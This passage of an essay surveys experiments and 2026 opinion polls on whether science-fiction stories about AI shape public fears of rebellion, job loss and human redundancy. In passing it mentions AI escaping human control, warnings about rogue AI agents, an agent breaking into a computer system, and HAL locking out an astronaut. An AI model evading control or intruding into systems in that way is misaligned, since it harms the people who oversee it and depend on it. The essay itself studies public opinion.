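With 500 people in each half, d, the smallest difference the study could reliably detect, is about 0.09, or nine percentage points. If the reminder had turned five people in every hundred against the weapons, the study would probably have missed it. The study also tested a reminder rather than a film, and both halves of the sample had lived with killer robots on screen for decades, so the reminder may have added little to what they had already seen.

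Young and Carpenter's respondents could also explain their views in their own words. They gave moral and tactical reasons, and few mentioned science fiction. Carpenter argues elsewhere that campaigners are using a fear they did not create. That seems right, but it doesn't explain where the fear came from.

Other experiments suggest that fiction can affect political views in unexpected ways. *It's the end of the world and they know it* (2018) reports three experiments in which dystopian stories made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The stories did not reduce people's trust in politics, although many had assumed that such stories do. The experiments were about politics in general, so they don't show whether stories about machines make people afraid of AI. They do show that measuring only fear might miss a story's other effects.

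The most recent large experiments used news instead of fiction. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, report three studies from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, along with their opening lines. Other groups read about harms AI is already causing or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep differences in style from affecting the results.

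In both studies that used a five-point scale, Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read the catastrophic headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point. On a ten-point scale the result was weaker, and could have been chance once they allowed for the number of hypotheses they had tested. They had registered 69 in advance, and if all had been false, three or four would still have passed the usual 5 per cent test by luck.

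A few sentences about machines escaping control can make people take that danger more seriously, at least while they are answering the survey. A story might do the same, but the comparison isn't straightforward. People may believe a headline because it looks like news, whereas readers know a novel is invented but may come to care about its events over several hours.

### What people say they fear

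Many Americans already have the fear these headlines were meant to produce. In September 2026, 38 per cent were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre the same month, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly.

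Answers like these depend partly on the question. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that used random samples and found that many people choose a middle answer if they can. Negative views still outnumbered positive ones in all five. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, when Pew worded the question slightly differently, the ratio was only about two to one.

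Americans are unusual in this. Chalfant (2026), in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. Hollywood sells its films about killer robots in most of those countries too. Local stories may also matter. The Royal Society contrasts the Terminator, the usual picture of AI in British newspapers, with Japan's Doraemon, a friendly robot cat. But countries also differ in wealth, politics and the kinds of work people do, and a comparison of 37 countries can't separate the effects of all these differences from the effects of films.

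### Revolt, unemployment or redundancy?

It is hard to tell from these polls which of the stories' futures people fear. A threat to human survival could come from robots that rebel, from an indifferent machine that uses up something we need, or from a person who uses AI to design a weapon. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about autonomous AI agents doing so. Revolt is therefore a common fear, but not the main one for most Americans.

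The British survey has a similar problem. In its sentence about uprising, respondents read only that computers might become more powerful than us. That describes supersession, and it fits Asimov's Machines, which never fight anyone, and the rebelling robots of *R.U.R.* equally well. The sentence about obsolescence combined over-reliance on machines with the replacement of people in jobs, relationships and social life. Cave and colleagues admit that this was an oversight, since they had meant it to be mainly about work. Someone who ticked "concerned" might have been thinking of dependence on machines, as in Forster's underground rooms, of unemployment, as among Vonnegut's machinists, or of loneliness.

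Fear of unemployment is easier to measure. In an earlier Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), from March, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. TechSpot reports that only 30 per cent in the same poll feared their own job might become obsolete. The gap suggests that many people expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found a similar but smaller gap. In that survey, 40 per cent expected AI to affect society badly over the next 20 years, and 31 per cent expected it to affect them badly.

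None of these polls included a question about redundancy in the full sense, which goes far beyond losing a job. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but they may have wanted this to prevent an attack, to protect their wages, or because they think people should govern themselves.

The closest thing to a test is a question about medical scans in the March poll. Even if AI had proved more accurate than people at reading scans, 81 per cent would want to rely on a person and AI together, 14 per cent on a person alone and 3 per cent on AI alone. This could mean that people want humans to keep a part in important decisions even when machines would decide better, which is what Lymphater wanted. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, thinks it reflects a lack of trust in AI. If so, some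 respondents may not have accepted the premise that AI was more accurate.

A pollster could separate these fears by asking people about a place like the automated port, where the townspeople are comfortable but the council is powerless. Those who found it frightening would fear redundancy itself, while those who didn't mind it would presumably be more worried about their wages or their lives.

### Other reasons to worry

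Old stories can't by themselves explain why public opinion of AI has become so much worse since 2021. *R.U.R.* was already a century old by then, and the first Terminator film was 37. The stories may still affect how people interpret whatever did change.

The most obvious change is that people now use AI. TechSpot notes that Americans' views of AI got worse even as the share who had never used AI tools fell from 33 to 27 per cent in about a year. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025) similarly found no improvement between 2024 and 2025. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, writes that people in wealthy countries with many daily users tend to be more fearful, which Gallup calls the "Paradox of the Worried West". This doesn't show that using AI frightens people, because the heaviest users within a worried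 country could still be the calmest.

Using AI doesn't seem to teach people much about it either, so it apparently doesn't correct any mistaken ideas they have got from films. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) describes a survey of 5,154 adults, who judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate and got 48 per cent right on average. Daily users were far more confident that they understood the basics, but they got 49 per cent right.

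News about jobs is probably a more important cause. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports that nearly eight in ten Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, while 6 per cent expect it to create more. Newspapers have long connected thinking machines with lost jobs. Oxford University Press (2018) quotes 1940s press reports about Turing's computers, which predicted that such machines would "make many people now essential redundant" and turn the rest into "moronic button-pushers". People who read those reports could have learned to fear redundancy without reading fiction.

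People have also heard warnings from AI developers. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, and that the risk of AI escaping control was "once the stuff of science fiction". These warnings ought to be persuasive because the leaders would lose money from a slowdown, but 74 per cent of Americans have little or no trust in them. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that, after such warnings, about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk.

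Recent warnings about rogue AI agents have had no obvious large effect on general opinion of AI. In March, before most of the warnings, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, after the warnings, the figure was 53 per cent. The warnings may have had more effect on fears about survival, which this question doesn't cover.

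Politics has made a clearer difference. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (2026), 42 per cent of American liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI might end humanity. By 2026, 61 per cent of liberals and 44 per cent of conservatives were. Both groups grew up with much the same films, so the films can't easily explain why concern rose only among liberals.

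Fiction could still affect public opinion by changing how people react to news. A report that an AI agent has broken into a computer system may alarm someone more if they have seen HAL lock an astronaut out of his ship. To test this, researchers could show people a film, a news report, both or neither, and see whether the combined effect is larger than the sum of the separate effects.

### Do the stories distract from present harms?

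Critics of these stories often worry mainly that they make people afraid of the wrong things. The Royal Society warned in 2018 that too much attention to implausible AI and humanlike robots could overshadow existing problems, such as biased decisions and the loss of privacy, which are harder to turn into a good story. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the journal *Nature* similarly told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

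This criticism assumes that people have a limited amount of worry, so concern about one danger leaves less for another. Hoes and Gilardi tested this assumption and mostly found it wrong. After reading about catastrophe, people were about as worried as before about bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and still thought these more likely than a catastrophe. In one of the three studies, the headlines seemed to make people think present harms mattered slightly less, but the effect disappeared in the larger study that followed. The AP-NORC poll also fits this finding, since similarly large shares of adults want the government to protect workers and to keep AI under control.

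Governments might behave differently from individuals, because a regulator with thirty staff can't assign all of them to both problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding and regulators' attention. Some critics say that talk of catastrophe does harm at this level by attracting hype and investment to AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) replies that the causation may be reversed, with ChatGPT bringing in the investment and fast progress then making more people worry about catastrophe.

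The criticism also holds only if the dangers remain distant. In 2018 the Royal Society thought that humanlike AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all. Eight years later machines outperform people at much intellectual work, so a government that had dismissed the subject as science fiction would have been badly prepared.

A better objection is that stories exaggerate how much machines want things. A humanlike robot that resents people is easy to imagine, and it encourages readers to look for hatred when the real problem may be a badly chosen instruction. This objection applies to Čapek's Radius and most films, but not to Forster's Machine or Dneprov's crabs, which have no grudge against anyone. The public also doesn't seem to have been misled very far, since more Americans worry about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do by itself.

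Defenders of the stories go further and say that they prepared people for real problems. The Conversation's *Science fiction helps us deal with science fact* makes this case using the Terminator's killer robots as an example, and the Royal Society agrees that stories can help people debate different futures before they arrive. But a story can prepare only the people it reaches. In the British survey, 44 per cent had heard that computers might become more powerful than us, but only 20 per cent had heard that we might come to prefer computers' company to other people's. Lem's "The Friend" might have warned people about the devotion that users later showed to GPT-4o, but in 2019 hardly anyone in Britain could have read it.

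Preparation is also of limited use to people who think they can't do anything. In the same survey, 62 per cent disagreed that they could influence how AI develops, and some gave the same reason as Lymphater's machine, that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. Cave and colleagues found that this feeling was unrelated to which of the eight ideas people had heard of, so stories in which the machines always win may not be to blame.
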